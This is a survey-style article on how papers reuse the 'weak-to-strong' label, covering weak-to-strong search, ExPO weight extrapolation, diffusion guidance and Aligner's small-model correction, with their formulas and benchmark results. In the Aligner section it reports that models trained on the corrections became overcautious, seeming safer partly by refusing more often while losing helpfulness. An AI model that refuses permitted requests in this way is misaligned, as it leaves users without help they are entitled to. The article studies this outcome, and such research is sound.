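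By 2026, some papers were using the label broadly enough to cover almost any of this work. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) presents inference-time alignment as "building on the Weak to Strong principle" and gives DExperts as an example. DExperts dates from 2021 and cannot have built on OpenAI's 2023 paper, so the phrase makes sense only if the "principle" is the general idea of steering a model from outside without retraining it. The jailbreaking paper relies on that idea too, but so do methods without a weak supervisor.

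At least one other security research team used the label and then dropped it. *AutoRAN* first appeared in May 2025 with "Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking" in its title, but its current subtitle is "Automated Hijacking of Safety Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models". A title search for the label therefore finds the paper only in databases that list the old title.

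## Weak-to-strong search, a decoding method presented as weak-to-strong generalization

Zhou and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published weak-to-strong search in May 2024. They cite the OpenAI paper and call their method "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization". This makes the name's link to OpenAI clearer than it is for the jailbreak, because Zhao and colleagues never said whether its name came from OpenAI.

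In weak-to-strong search, a large model writes several possible continuations of an answer, and a pair of small models scores them. The search keeps the best ones, and the large model continues from them. The large model's weights never change, so whether the method counts as weak-to-strong generalization depends on whether the term covers guiding a model without training it.

### What the search maximises

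The score is the log-probability difference from emulated fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues look for answers that the small tuned model finds much more likely than its untuned original does, as long as the large model could plausibly have written them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{large}}\right)\le\epsilon$$

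The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and the condition on the right limits how far the results can differ from the large model's usual output. Emulated fine-tuning uses the same components, but it changes the large model's probabilities at every token. The search keeps those probabilities unchanged and chooses among pieces of text the large model has already generated.

Choosing between unfinished answers is risky, because a good opening can lead to a bad ending. Zhou and colleagues argue that the log-probability difference is a reasonable guide even halfway through. Their argument builds on a paper that Rafailov and three co-authors had posted a month earlier. If the small tuned model is the best possible one for its reward, then for every token except the last

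$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})} = V(x,y_{\le t}) - V(x,y_{<t})$$

*V* is the value of a partial answer, which is its expected final reward minus the penalty for drifting from the untuned model. Summing these differences cancels the intermediate values and leaves the value of the current text minus the value of the prompt alone. All candidates share the prompt, so ranking them by score is the same as ranking them by value.

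One weakness is that *V* is based on the small tuned model finishing the answer, but in the search the large model finishes it. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the score as an approximation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs examples in which beam search fails even with exact values of this kind, unless the number of drafts it keeps grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

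### Chunk-level beam search

Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts and extends each by one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues extend them by a chunk of several tokens instead. Three numbers control their version: *W* is how many drafts survive each round, *K* is how many continuations the large model writes for each draft, and *L* is the length of a continuation in tokens. Each round has three steps:

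1. The large model samples *K* chunks of *L* tokens for each of the *W* drafts.
2. The small pair scores all *W* × *K* extended drafts, each from its first token.
3. The software keeps the *W* drafts with the highest scores and discards the rest.

The rounds continue until every surviving draft is a complete answer, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

The following example round uses invented scores, with *W* = 2 and *K* = 2. The user has asked how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth, and the search has kept two drafts so far. Draft A is "Blot the stain with a cloth" and draft B is "Wine stains are a common problem".

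| Draft | New chunk | Log-probability, small tuned | Log-probability, small untuned | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ", then rinse it in cold water" | −14.0 | −16.5 | +2.5 | Yes |
| A | ", since red wine comes from grapes" | −17.1 | −17.4 | +0.3 | No |
| B | ", but salt will absorb the liquid" | −15.2 | −17.0 | +1.8 | Yes |
| B | ", and many people have them" | −13.0 | −12.1 | −0.9 | No |

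The tuned model gives the last draft the highest probability of the four, but the untuned model gives it an even higher probability, so it gets the lowest score. The search favors text that tuning made more likely under the small model, so bland text that any model would produce gains no advantage. In the next round, the large model writes two more chunks for each survivor. Both survivors of a round can come from the same draft, in which case the other draft is dropped.

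The large model generates every chunk, and the search chooses among only a few at a time, which keeps the text close to the model's normal output without calculating the KL divergence in the objective. Raising *W* × *K* or shortening the chunks gives the small pair more influence and requires more computation. Zhou and colleagues warn that too much influence leads to over-optimization, where the search finds text that scores well because the score is flawed.

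Two known methods are special cases of this procedure. With *W* = 1, *K* = *N* and no limit on chunk length, the large model writes *N* complete answers and the pair picks one, which is best-of-*N* sampling. With one-token chunks and every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation, it becomes ordinary beam search.

Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning combine the models' scores for individual tokens, so all the models need the same vocabulary. In weak-to-strong search, the small models receive only text from the large one, and the software can split that text into the small models' own tokens. The example code that Zhou and colleagues released uses two small models that share a vocabulary to guide Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a different one. The method doesn't need the large model's probabilities either, so it also works on a commercial model that returns only text.

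### Film reviews and summaries

Zhou and colleagues first tested the search on two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. A "gold" reward model, rather than human judges, produced the preferences used to tune the small model and scored the final results.

The small model was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The researchers first trained it on both good and bad example answers to teach it the format, and used the result as the "untuned" model. They then tuned a copy on the preferences. This pair guided four larger models, with *W* = 4, *K* = 4 and *L* = 5. The table gives average gold rewards for two of the four, on a different scale for each task. Ordinary sampling here means *W* = 1 and *K* = 1, so there is only one candidate and the pair has no effect.

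| Large model | Reviews, ordinary sampling | Reviews, search | Summaries, ordinary sampling | Summaries, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 1.77 | 4.52 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.86 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 1.61 |

For summaries, the search clearly beat both emulated fine-tuning and best-of-16 sampling with the same small pair. For film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search on the models that shared GPT-2's vocabulary, once the researchers picked the best of five steering strengths. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", can make a review positive, while improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text.

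The review task is a poor example of weak guidance because the smaller model was better at it. The tuned GPT-2 scored about 4.6, well above both large models before the search and still slightly above them afterwards. The summary task fits the name better, because most of the large models were already better at it than the tuned GPT-2, and its guidance still improved their summaries. Zhou and colleagues claim weak-to-strong generalization for the summaries but not for the reviews.

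### AlpacaEval 2.0

The best-known results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with its own and chose the better one. The resulting win rate is corrected for answer length.

Zhou and colleagues tuned no models for this test. They used two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that other developers had released. The tuned model was Zephyr in one pair, with a win rate of 13.2%, and Tulu in the other, with 9.5%. The large models date from 2023 and 2024, and all had already been trained to follow instructions.

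| Large model | Alone | Best-of-*N*, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 19.8% |

The search improved every model with either pair of small models. Emulated fine-tuning, possible only for the two Llama 2 models, changed their win rates by about a point or less, usually downwards. Beam search without any small models also had little effect, raising Llama-3-70B-Instruct by half a point and lowering Llama-3-8B-Instruct by one point. The search's gains therefore depend on the small pair.

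The gains depend less on the search itself. Best-of-*N* produced the same number of candidates and used the same scores, but only once, to choose among the candidates at the end. With the Zephyr pair, it gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained from the search, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct 3.6 of 4.1. Zhou and colleagues describe the search as significantly better than best-of-*N* on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the difference was half a point with Zephyr and 1.2 points with Tulu. They had to use chunks of 100 tokens for that model because the commercial interface didn't store earlier text and had to reprocess it for every chunk. Longer chunks make the search more like best-of-*N*.

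Two separate reward models also mostly scored the search's answers higher. The exception was Llama-2-70b-chat with the Tulu pair, where both scored emulated fine-tuning higher.

In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the log-probability difference with a small model trained to predict the value of partial answers. The trained model was better at ranking chunks, but the log-probability difference was more useful for adjusting single tokens. The same two researchers had led the work on weak-to-strong search, so they were in effect replacing the score in their own method.

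### Is there a ceiling?

As a ceiling for this method on the reviews and the summaries, Zhou and colleagues tuned copies of the larger models directly on the correct preferences. They used the same tuning method as for GPT-2 and plotted the scores beside those of the small model, the large model alone and the guided large model. On summaries, the guided models nearly matched the directly tuned ones.

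These experiments therefore contain all three scores needed for a PGR, although the researchers did not calculate one. Direct tuning is a less reliable upper limit here than in the OpenAI experiment, because a search can select better answers than the tuned model typically writes. In the appendix's sample summaries of one Reddit post, the search summary has a higher gold reward than the directly tuned model's summary for all four large models.

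The AlpacaEval results, which feature in the abstract, have no such comparison. Zhou and colleagues explain that they could not reproduce the training that turned the small untuned models into Zephyr and Tulu, and so could not apply it to a large model. The 3.5-point gain for Llama-3-70B-Instruct could therefore be most of what training on Zephyr's preference data would have achieved, or only a small part.

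### Does guidance without training count?

Zhou and colleagues call the method an instance of weak-to-strong generalization if the small models are weaker than the large one. The algorithm would run the same way with small models stronger than the large one, so the label describes one use of it. Even on AlpacaEval the condition does not always hold, since Zephyr had a higher win rate than Llama-2-7b-chat.

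Where it does hold, the method resembles the OpenAI experiment because the guidance draws on abilities the strong model already has. The large model generates every word of the answer, and the two small models only help select it. With guidance, the large model performs better than its guide and better than it does alone.

But beating the guide is easy in this setting, because the large model already did so without guidance. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a win rate of 34.4% on its own, against 13.2% for Zephyr. Choosing among the large model's chunks at random would still have given about 34%. The informative comparison is between the large model with and without guidance. A gain there shows that the guidance was useful, but not that the large model went beyond what its supervisor taught it.

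The lack of training is the most obvious objection to calling weak-to-strong search a form of weak-to-strong generalization, but it is not decisive on its own. Burns and colleagues treated few-shot prompting with weak labels as weak-to-strong learning, though it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and they measured a performance ceiling by running the same prompts with correct labels.

In both the prompting experiment and the training experiments, the weak model labels some examples and the strong model then answers new questions by itself. "Generalization" is an apt word for this because the strong model has to apply what it learned from the labelled examples to unlabelled cases. In weak-to-strong search, by contrast, the pair of small models scores every chunk of every answer, and without the pair the large model behaves as it did before.

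The methods also differ in how a supervisor's mistakes affect the result. A student trained on weak labels can learn to give answers that differ from them, as OpenAI's students did. In the search, the large model can only limit the candidates, and the small pair always chooses among them. More computation then increases the effect of the pair's errors, because the pair has more candidates among which to find one it wrongly scores highly.

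It is also unclear how weak the guidance was, because the win rates of 13.2% and 9.5% measure how well Zephyr and Tulu write, while the search relies on how well each pair ranks text written by another model. Tuning raised Tulu's own win rate by less than half a point, from 9.0% to 9.5%, yet the Tulu pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's by 4.7 points. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026) write that the small pair in a similar method for image models "contributes information, not capability". On that view, a pair that writes poorly could still rank text well. OpenAI's weak supervisors, by contrast, were weak at supervision itself, since their labels were often wrong.

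An experiment in the appendix fits the definition better than the main method does because it used a weaker model's output to train a stronger one, although that output consisted of scores rather than labels. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two larger models to write positive reviews, with the score from the GPT-2 pair as the reward. They report weak-to-strong generalization here too, relative to the tuned GPT-2's score of 4.6, but call these results preliminary.

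Weak-to-strong search differs from the template on three of the five tests. The main method fails on roles because the large model learns nothing from the pair. It derives from preference training and emulated fine-tuning, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Its stated purpose is mainly to avoid the expense of tuning large models, and Zhou and colleagues do not discuss supervising superhuman systems in the introduction. The result on measure is mixed, because only the smaller experiments have a ceiling. Zhou and colleagues clearly cite the OpenAI paper, but they use the citation to name a phenomenon and took no metric or procedure from the paper.

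This use of the label is classed as *idea borrowed*. Zhou and colleagues credit OpenAI with the idea that a weak model can improve a strong one, and they implement it with older tools. Their method could be a response to the weak-to-strong *problem*, but calling it weak-to-strong *generalization* stretches the term.

The lead researchers soon stopped describing the method as weak-to-strong generalization. Four months later, Liu and colleagues described weak-to-strong search as beam search over chunks with one kind of value function, and emulated fine-tuning as the same function applied to tokens. Their introduction and related-work review do not mention weak-to-strong generalization.

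Other researchers differ on whether to classify the method as weak-to-strong generalization. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) includes it in research that "broadened" the application of weak-to-strong generalization. Xie and colleagues reserve the term for the weak supervision of strong models during training, and list weak-to-strong search separately, with DExperts, proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning.

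## Weak-to-strong extrapolation, a title adopted in 2024 and dropped in 2025

The jailbreak and the search both use small models to influence a larger one. ExPO, short for "model extrapolation", instead uses two checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model, one from before preference training and one from after it. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to find what the training changed, then move the later weights further in that direction. This produces a third model without more training, and it often performs better than the other two.

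Zheng and colleagues posted the paper in April 2024, a month before weak-to-strong search appeared. A year later they took "weak-to-strong" out of the title.

### Extending the line between two checkpoints

The idea comes from weight averaging, a common way to merge models. Mixing the weights of two models that share a starting point often produces a working model, which usually performs somewhere between the two. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they mixed a model trained only on example answers with a copy that had also gone through preference training.

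They then turned the calculation around. Suppose the preference-trained model, with weights θ₁, is itself a mixture of the earlier model, θ₀, and some unknown better model, θ₂:

$$\theta_1 = (1-\gamma)\,\theta_0 + \gamma\,\theta_2$$

Solving for the unknown model gives

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\gamma} - 1$$

The number α sets how far to go beyond the trained model, and it is the same for every weight. The formula produces weights for any α but does not guarantee that they make a good model.

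In a made-up example, a model has a single weight, θ, and its reward is 10 − (θ − 3)², so the best possible weight is 3. Preference training has moved the weight from 1 to 2 and raised the reward from 6 to 9.

| α | New weight | Reward predicted from the slope at 2 | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 15 | 6 |

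The third column is a first-order approximation, which treats the reward as a straight line near the trained model. Zheng and colleagues use an approximation of this kind to justify the method. For a reward *J* and many weights, it reads

$$J(\theta_1 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta) \approx J(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\nabla J(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$$

The gradient ∇*J* measures how steeply the reward rises with each weight. If the reward is still rising in the direction that training took, the last term is positive and a small enough extra step will increase the reward. The approximation ignores curvature, so it can't be used to determine how large a step is safe. In the example, the gain peaks at α = 1 and has disappeared by α = 2.

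Even when training has raised the reward, moving the weights further in the same direction may lower it. If training had moved the weight from 1 to 3.5, the reward would have risen from 6 to 9.75, but any further step in that direction would reduce it. Zheng and colleagues therefore require that the trained model has not yet reached its optimum and that the change in its weights points accurately towards better alignment with human preferences.

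They find α by trial and error. They try several values, use a separate reward model to score each resulting model's answers to a set of development prompts, and keep the α with the best score. The best α was much larger for models trained on less preference data. It was 8 for a model trained on a tenth of the data, 2.5 for one trained on a fifth and 0.3 for one trained on all of it. With α at 8, the final weights are nine times as far from the starting point as the trained model's weights were.

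### Results of 2024

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from example answers and trained copies of it on different shares of about 61,000 preference comparisons, using the direct method of Rafailov and colleagues. They then applied ExPO to each copy and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used for weak-to-strong search. The first two win-rate columns in this table are corrected for answer length.

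| Preference data used | Win rate | Win rate with ExPO | Gain | Gain without length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.9 | 3.3 |

With ExPO, the model trained on 20% of the data beat the fully trained model by four points, 21.3% to 17.3%. This slightly overstates the method's advantage, because applying ExPO to the fully trained model as well cuts the lead to 1.1 points, and the extrapolated models used a reward model that ordinary training did not. Longer answers also seem to account for part of the improvement, since the correction for length in the last column halves the gain of the model trained on 10% of the data.

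The method did save computation, though. Training on all the data took 12 GPU-hours, while training on a fifth of it took 2.5, and the search for α added about half an hour on one GPU.

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to finished models that other developers released. The model tulu-2-dpo-70b, which has 70 billion parameters and is based on Llama 2, gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%, about level with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 (25.3%). Two smaller models from the same family, trained on the same data, gained 2.1 points (13 billion parameters) and 1.5 points (7 billion).

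Every released model improved, but some only slightly. Zephyr, one of the weak guides in weak-to-strong search, rose from 13.2% to 14.0%, and a difference that small on 805 prompts could be due to chance. The introduction to the May 2024 version gives 6.8 points as the largest gain for released models, but the largest gain in its results table is 4.5 points, for tulu-2-dpo-70b.

### When extrapolation fails

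ExPO exaggerates whatever training changed, including unwanted changes. In the preference data for the main experiment, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model could learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a model trained on 40% of the data, even a small α made its answers much longer, without a lasting improvement in reward. They suspect the model had learned this length bias. The bias could also explain why 20% of the data gave a better starting point for extrapolation than all of it did.

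Training on the same 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or more passes had a similar effect. The model's reward before ExPO rose somewhat, but ExPO then improved it less, and the final result was worse than with the default settings.

The choice of checkpoints matters even more. Zheng and colleagues tried several other pairs of models, and none of them worked:

- Extrapolating from a base model to its fine-tuned version made the answers worse. This stage of training mainly teaches a model to follow instructions and use a particular format, and exaggerating the format doesn't help.
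- With two fine-tuned models built on different base models, the result could easily collapse altogether. Their weights were probably too far apart for the line between them to mean anything.
- Successive releases of the OpenChat model gave no benefit, and neither did successive releases of Google's Gemma. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer model had not started from the older one's weights, so the difference between them did not follow the path of any training run.

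ExPO needs both a preference-trained model and the exact checkpoint from which that training began. Many developers do not release the earlier checkpoint, so Zheng and colleagues could not test the method on Llama 3 or Qwen.

The 2025 version adds another drawback. Preference training can make a model worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax, and Zheng and colleagues found that ExPO can increase it. The extra loss was usually smaller for models that had already been through full preference training.

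### A different meaning of "weak"

For Burns and colleagues, a weak model is a less capable supervisor. In the jailbreaking paper, "weak" mostly means small. Zheng and colleagues use it for a model that is less well aligned with human preferences, and their weak and strong models are the same size. Their formula creates the strong model without any supervision from the weak one, and "weak-to-strong" describes the direction in which the weights change.

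ExPO therefore fails the roles test more clearly than the decoding methods do, because neither checkpoint labels, scores or corrects anything for the other. The small models in weak-to-strong search at least score the large model's outputs.

Burns and colleagues use their ceiling to isolate the damage done by wrong labels. On the measure test, the fully trained model looks like a ceiling because it shows what the complete dataset can achieve, but here the labels are of the same quality throughout and only the amount of training differs. If the model trained on 20% of the data is set at 0 and the fully trained model at 1, the extrapolated model scores about 1.9, which suggests that full training was never an upper limit.

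The paper's stated purpose is to save computation and data, with no mention of supervising systems more capable than people. Its method builds on weight averaging and "task arithmetic", in which researchers had already added and subtracted the weight changes from fine-tuning. The May 2024 version does not cite the OpenAI paper by Burns and colleagues, though it does cite a 2018 study of weight averaging by Pavel Izmailov, the OpenAI paper's second author, and others.

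The verdict is *name shared*. The title may still echo OpenAI's, because it appeared only two months after the cluster of similar titles in February 2024. It also works as a plain description, because Zheng and colleagues call one end of their line "weaker" and the other "stronger".

### How the label left the paper

In the May 2024 version, the label "weak-to-strong extrapolation" appeared only twice, in the title and in brackets just before the formula. The method already had another name, "ExPO", which stood for "model extrapolation" from the start. However, the words "weaker" and "stronger" appeared throughout, and the symbols for the two ends of the line had the subscripts *w* and *s*.

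*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* kept its title for a workshop at ICML in 2024, but the abstract in the workshop listing no longer used the words "weak" or "strong". It called the two checkpoints "the initial and the aligned models". The label stayed in the title until 2025.

Zheng and colleagues revised the paper on 8 April 2025, nearly a year after the previous version, and retitled it "Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment". The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published it under that title in its conference proceedings that July. The subscripts also changed from letters to the numbers 0, 1 and 2.

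The only comment in the public revision history is "ACL 2025", which doesn't explain the new title. There is no evidence that reviewers asked for the change or that the team wanted to avoid confusion with OpenAI's work, though either is possible. The simplest explanation is that the new title matches the method's name and the paper's new emphasis. The abstract of *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025) opens with the large amount of computation that preference training requires and presents ExPO as a way to get the same result with fewer training steps.

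In that abstract, Zheng and colleagues now start from the observation that preference training changes a model's weights only slightly and adds no new knowledge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had similarly suggested that weak labels draw out abilities a model already has. The similarity would have been a natural reason to mention weak-to-strong generalization, but this version dropped the label. The 2025 review of related work covers preference training, methods that blend several models' token predictions, and weight averaging, but not weak-to-strong generalization. The paper does cite *Aligner*, the other retitled paper, under its old "weak-to-strong correction" title as an example of efficient alignment.

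A search for the label in titles now finds the workshop paper and misses the ACL one, though the method is the same.

### Weak-to-strong guidance in image generation

The same algebra carries the label in research on diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance*, write the general formula as

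$$v = v_{\text{weak}} + w\,(v_{\text{strong}} - v_{\text{weak}})$$

where each *v* is a prediction of how the image should change next. When *w* is greater than 1, the result lies beyond the strong prediction, and setting *w* to 1 + α gives the ExPO formula. The difference is that ExPO changes the weights once, while guidance adjusts the prediction at every step. The weak prediction usually comes from a handicapped version of the same model. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique since the early 2020s, hides the user's prompt from it. Other methods skip some of its layers or use a smaller, less-trained model. The weak version serves as a bad example, much as the small model does in contrastive decoding.

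Yuan and colleagues hide the prompt during the early, noisy steps and skip layers during the later ones. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 1,000 image captions. An automatic estimate of human preference rose from 21.2 without guidance to 27.3 with layers skipped throughout, 29.2 with the prompt hidden throughout and 29.7 with the combination. On a separate score for visual appeal, the combination and layer-skipping both scored 5.7, while hiding the prompt scored 5.3.

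The link to OpenAI becomes less direct with each paper. Bai, Sugiyama and Xie (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection*, credit Burns and colleagues, along with the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, for showing that weak models can help in training, and say they are bringing the concept to image generation. That counts as *idea borrowed*, although their method uses the weak model as something to move away from. Yuan and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues but not Burns and colleagues. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, cite Yuan and colleagues but not Bai or Burns and their colleagues, so Yuan's and He's papers both count as *name shared*. *SWIFT* comes nearest to the template in one respect, because a weak model's output helps to train a stronger one. But He and colleagues have the correct image for every training example, and they shift the training target past it, away from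 the weak model's prediction.

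## Weak-to-strong correction, in which a small model rewrites a larger model's answers

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues introduced a method in which a large model writes a complete draft and a small model rewrites it as the final answer. In weak-to-strong search, the small models only choose among the large model's drafts. *Aligner* appeared in February 2024, less than eight weeks after OpenAI's paper, and its original subtitle was "Achieving Efficient Alignment through Weak-to-Strong Correction".

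The paper also contains an experiment that uses the small model's corrections to train larger models. That experiment is much closer to OpenAI's than the method in the title is.

### Learning to edit

Aligner learns from about 50,000 triples, each containing a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Eight open models wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised them to be more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving an answer unchanged if it already met the team's principles.

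Training is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the small model receives the original answer along with the question. It learns to give the corrected answer a high probability by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

where *x* is the question, *y_o* the original answer, *y_c* the corrected one and μ_φ the small model. Nothing in the formula refers to the large model's weights or probabilities, so one trained Aligner can edit text from any model, including commercial ones that return only text.

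Ji and colleagues justify this objective by treating the two models as one system. The chance that the system produces a given correction is a sum over every draft *y_k* that the large model π_θ might write, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{k} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)$$

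Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on the small model, so training the small model lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. The bound can be very loose because any particular long draft has a tiny probability. The argument therefore explains the choice of objective better than it predicts the results.

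A model trained only on corrections might rewrite answers that were already good. Ji and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that trains the model to copy the original answer, then train it on real corrections. In the first version of the paper, a warm-up on 10,000 of the 50,000 examples worked best.

In one of the paper's examples, Aligner both copies and edits GPT-4's answer. A user asks for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence. GPT-4 suggests a backhanded compliment and adds that it is better to be kind. Aligner drops the insult and expands the advice about kindness.

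### Results on eleven models

Ji and colleagues applied Aligners of three sizes to 11 models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original. The score is the share of comparisons the corrections won minus the share they lost. If the corrections win 60 of 100 comparisons, lose 20 and draw 20, the score is +40%.

The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on two sets of 700 prompts, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, both designed to test safety.

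| Model corrected | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +30.3% | +69.4% | +42.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% |

Harmlessness improved for all 11 models on both datasets. Helpfulness usually improved too, but on HarmfulQA it fell for three models, including Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already trained extensively for safety.

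Aligner's average gain in helpfulness on these two sets was 21.9%. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings gives 68.9%, which matches the average for two other tests, one of empathy and one of summarising dialogues. The lower figure is the better measure of how much Aligner improves answers to risky questions.

The best-known result comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Zhou and Zheng and their colleagues also used. Adding a 2-billion-parameter Aligner to GPT-4 Turbo raised the larger model's length-corrected win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, slightly above the 57.5% of GPT-4 Omni, a newer OpenAI model.

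These gains come partly from a stronger model. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections in the training data, so an Aligner that improves GPT-4's answers is partly applying edits it learned from GPT-4.

"Weak" is also a loose description of the editor. In the first version of the paper, which had "weak-to-strong" in its title, Ji and colleagues trained Aligners with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and used the largest to correct models a tenth of its size. The later version drops "weak-to-strong" from the title, although it replaces the 70-billion-parameter Aligner with a 2-billion-parameter one that fits the label better.

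### Training larger models on the corrections

The training experiment appears in an appendix. It has four steps:

1. A model answers a set of questions.
2. Aligner corrects the answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on the corrections, which serve as weak labels.
4. Judges compare the fine-tuned student's answers to new questions with its answers from before the training, and also with Aligner's corrections of those earlier answers.

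The students were Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-13B and Alpaca2-70B. Only the last two had more parameters than their supervisor. The scores below are averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Student | Supervisor | Against its earlier answers: helpful | Against its earlier answers: harmless | Against Aligner's corrections: helpful | Against Aligner's corrections: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | +14.0% | +63.7% | −15.1% | +5.4% |
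| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | +28.4% | +59.6% | −10.4% | +4.1% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | +8.2% | +61.6% | −53.1% | +8.9% |

All three students improved on their earlier answers, and Ji and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. But Burns and colleagues use the term for a student that outperforms its *supervisor*. By that standard the result is mixed, because the students were slightly more harmless than the supervisor's corrections but clearly less helpful. On HarmfulQA, judges found the 70-billion-parameter student less helpful than Aligner's correction on 553 of 700 questions.

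The gain in harmlessness may also be easier to achieve than it looks. Ji and colleagues note that a model can become safer just by refusing more often. They attribute the students' lower helpfulness to overly cautious answers.

Other training methods made this problem worse. When the team trained Alpaca-7B by reinforcement learning, with the corrections as the preferred answers, its helpfulness score against its earlier answers was −38.9%. With direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, the score was −51.3%. Alpaca2-13B did better, scoring +21.6% with reinforcement learning and −9.6% with direct preference optimization.

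The design differs from OpenAI's in two other ways. Burns and colleagues had the weak model label questions that were not in its training data, whereas Ji and colleagues took the questions from Aligner's training data. Aligner also receives a draft answer with each question, while OpenAI's weak models received only the question. The description of the method implies that each student supplied its own drafts, but a note to the results attributes them to Alpaca-7B. If that applies to all three students, the 70-billion-parameter model learned from rewrites of answers from a model a tenth of its size, which might help explain why it fell so far behind the corrections of its own drafts.

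### The missing ceiling

The experiment passes the roles test, because a small model's output trains a larger one. It passes only half of the measure test, because it compares the student with its supervisor, using Aligner's corrections, but reports no ceiling or PGR.

The team had also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B directly on the 50,000 original corrections by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and people, and this model could have served as a ceiling for the smallest student. They compared it with Aligner's corrections but not with the student. Aligner's corrections were about as harmless as this model's answers (+0.4%) and much more helpful (+23.1%). A PGR for helpfulness would therefore have made no sense, because the supervisor would have been above the ceiling.

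The first version also compares students with Meta's chat models. The 13-billion-parameter student was less helpful than Llama-2-13B-Chat (−11.4%) but more harmless (+20.8%). Both were trained from the same base model, but Meta used different training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of weak labels either.

The five tests therefore give different answers for the two parts of the paper:

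| Test | Rewriting answers | Training on the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Cites Burns and colleagues for the idea | Cites them for the training set-up and explains how this one differs |
| Roles | The large model learns nothing | The corrections train the large model |
| Measure | Comparison with the uncorrected model | Comparison with the supervisor, but no ceiling |
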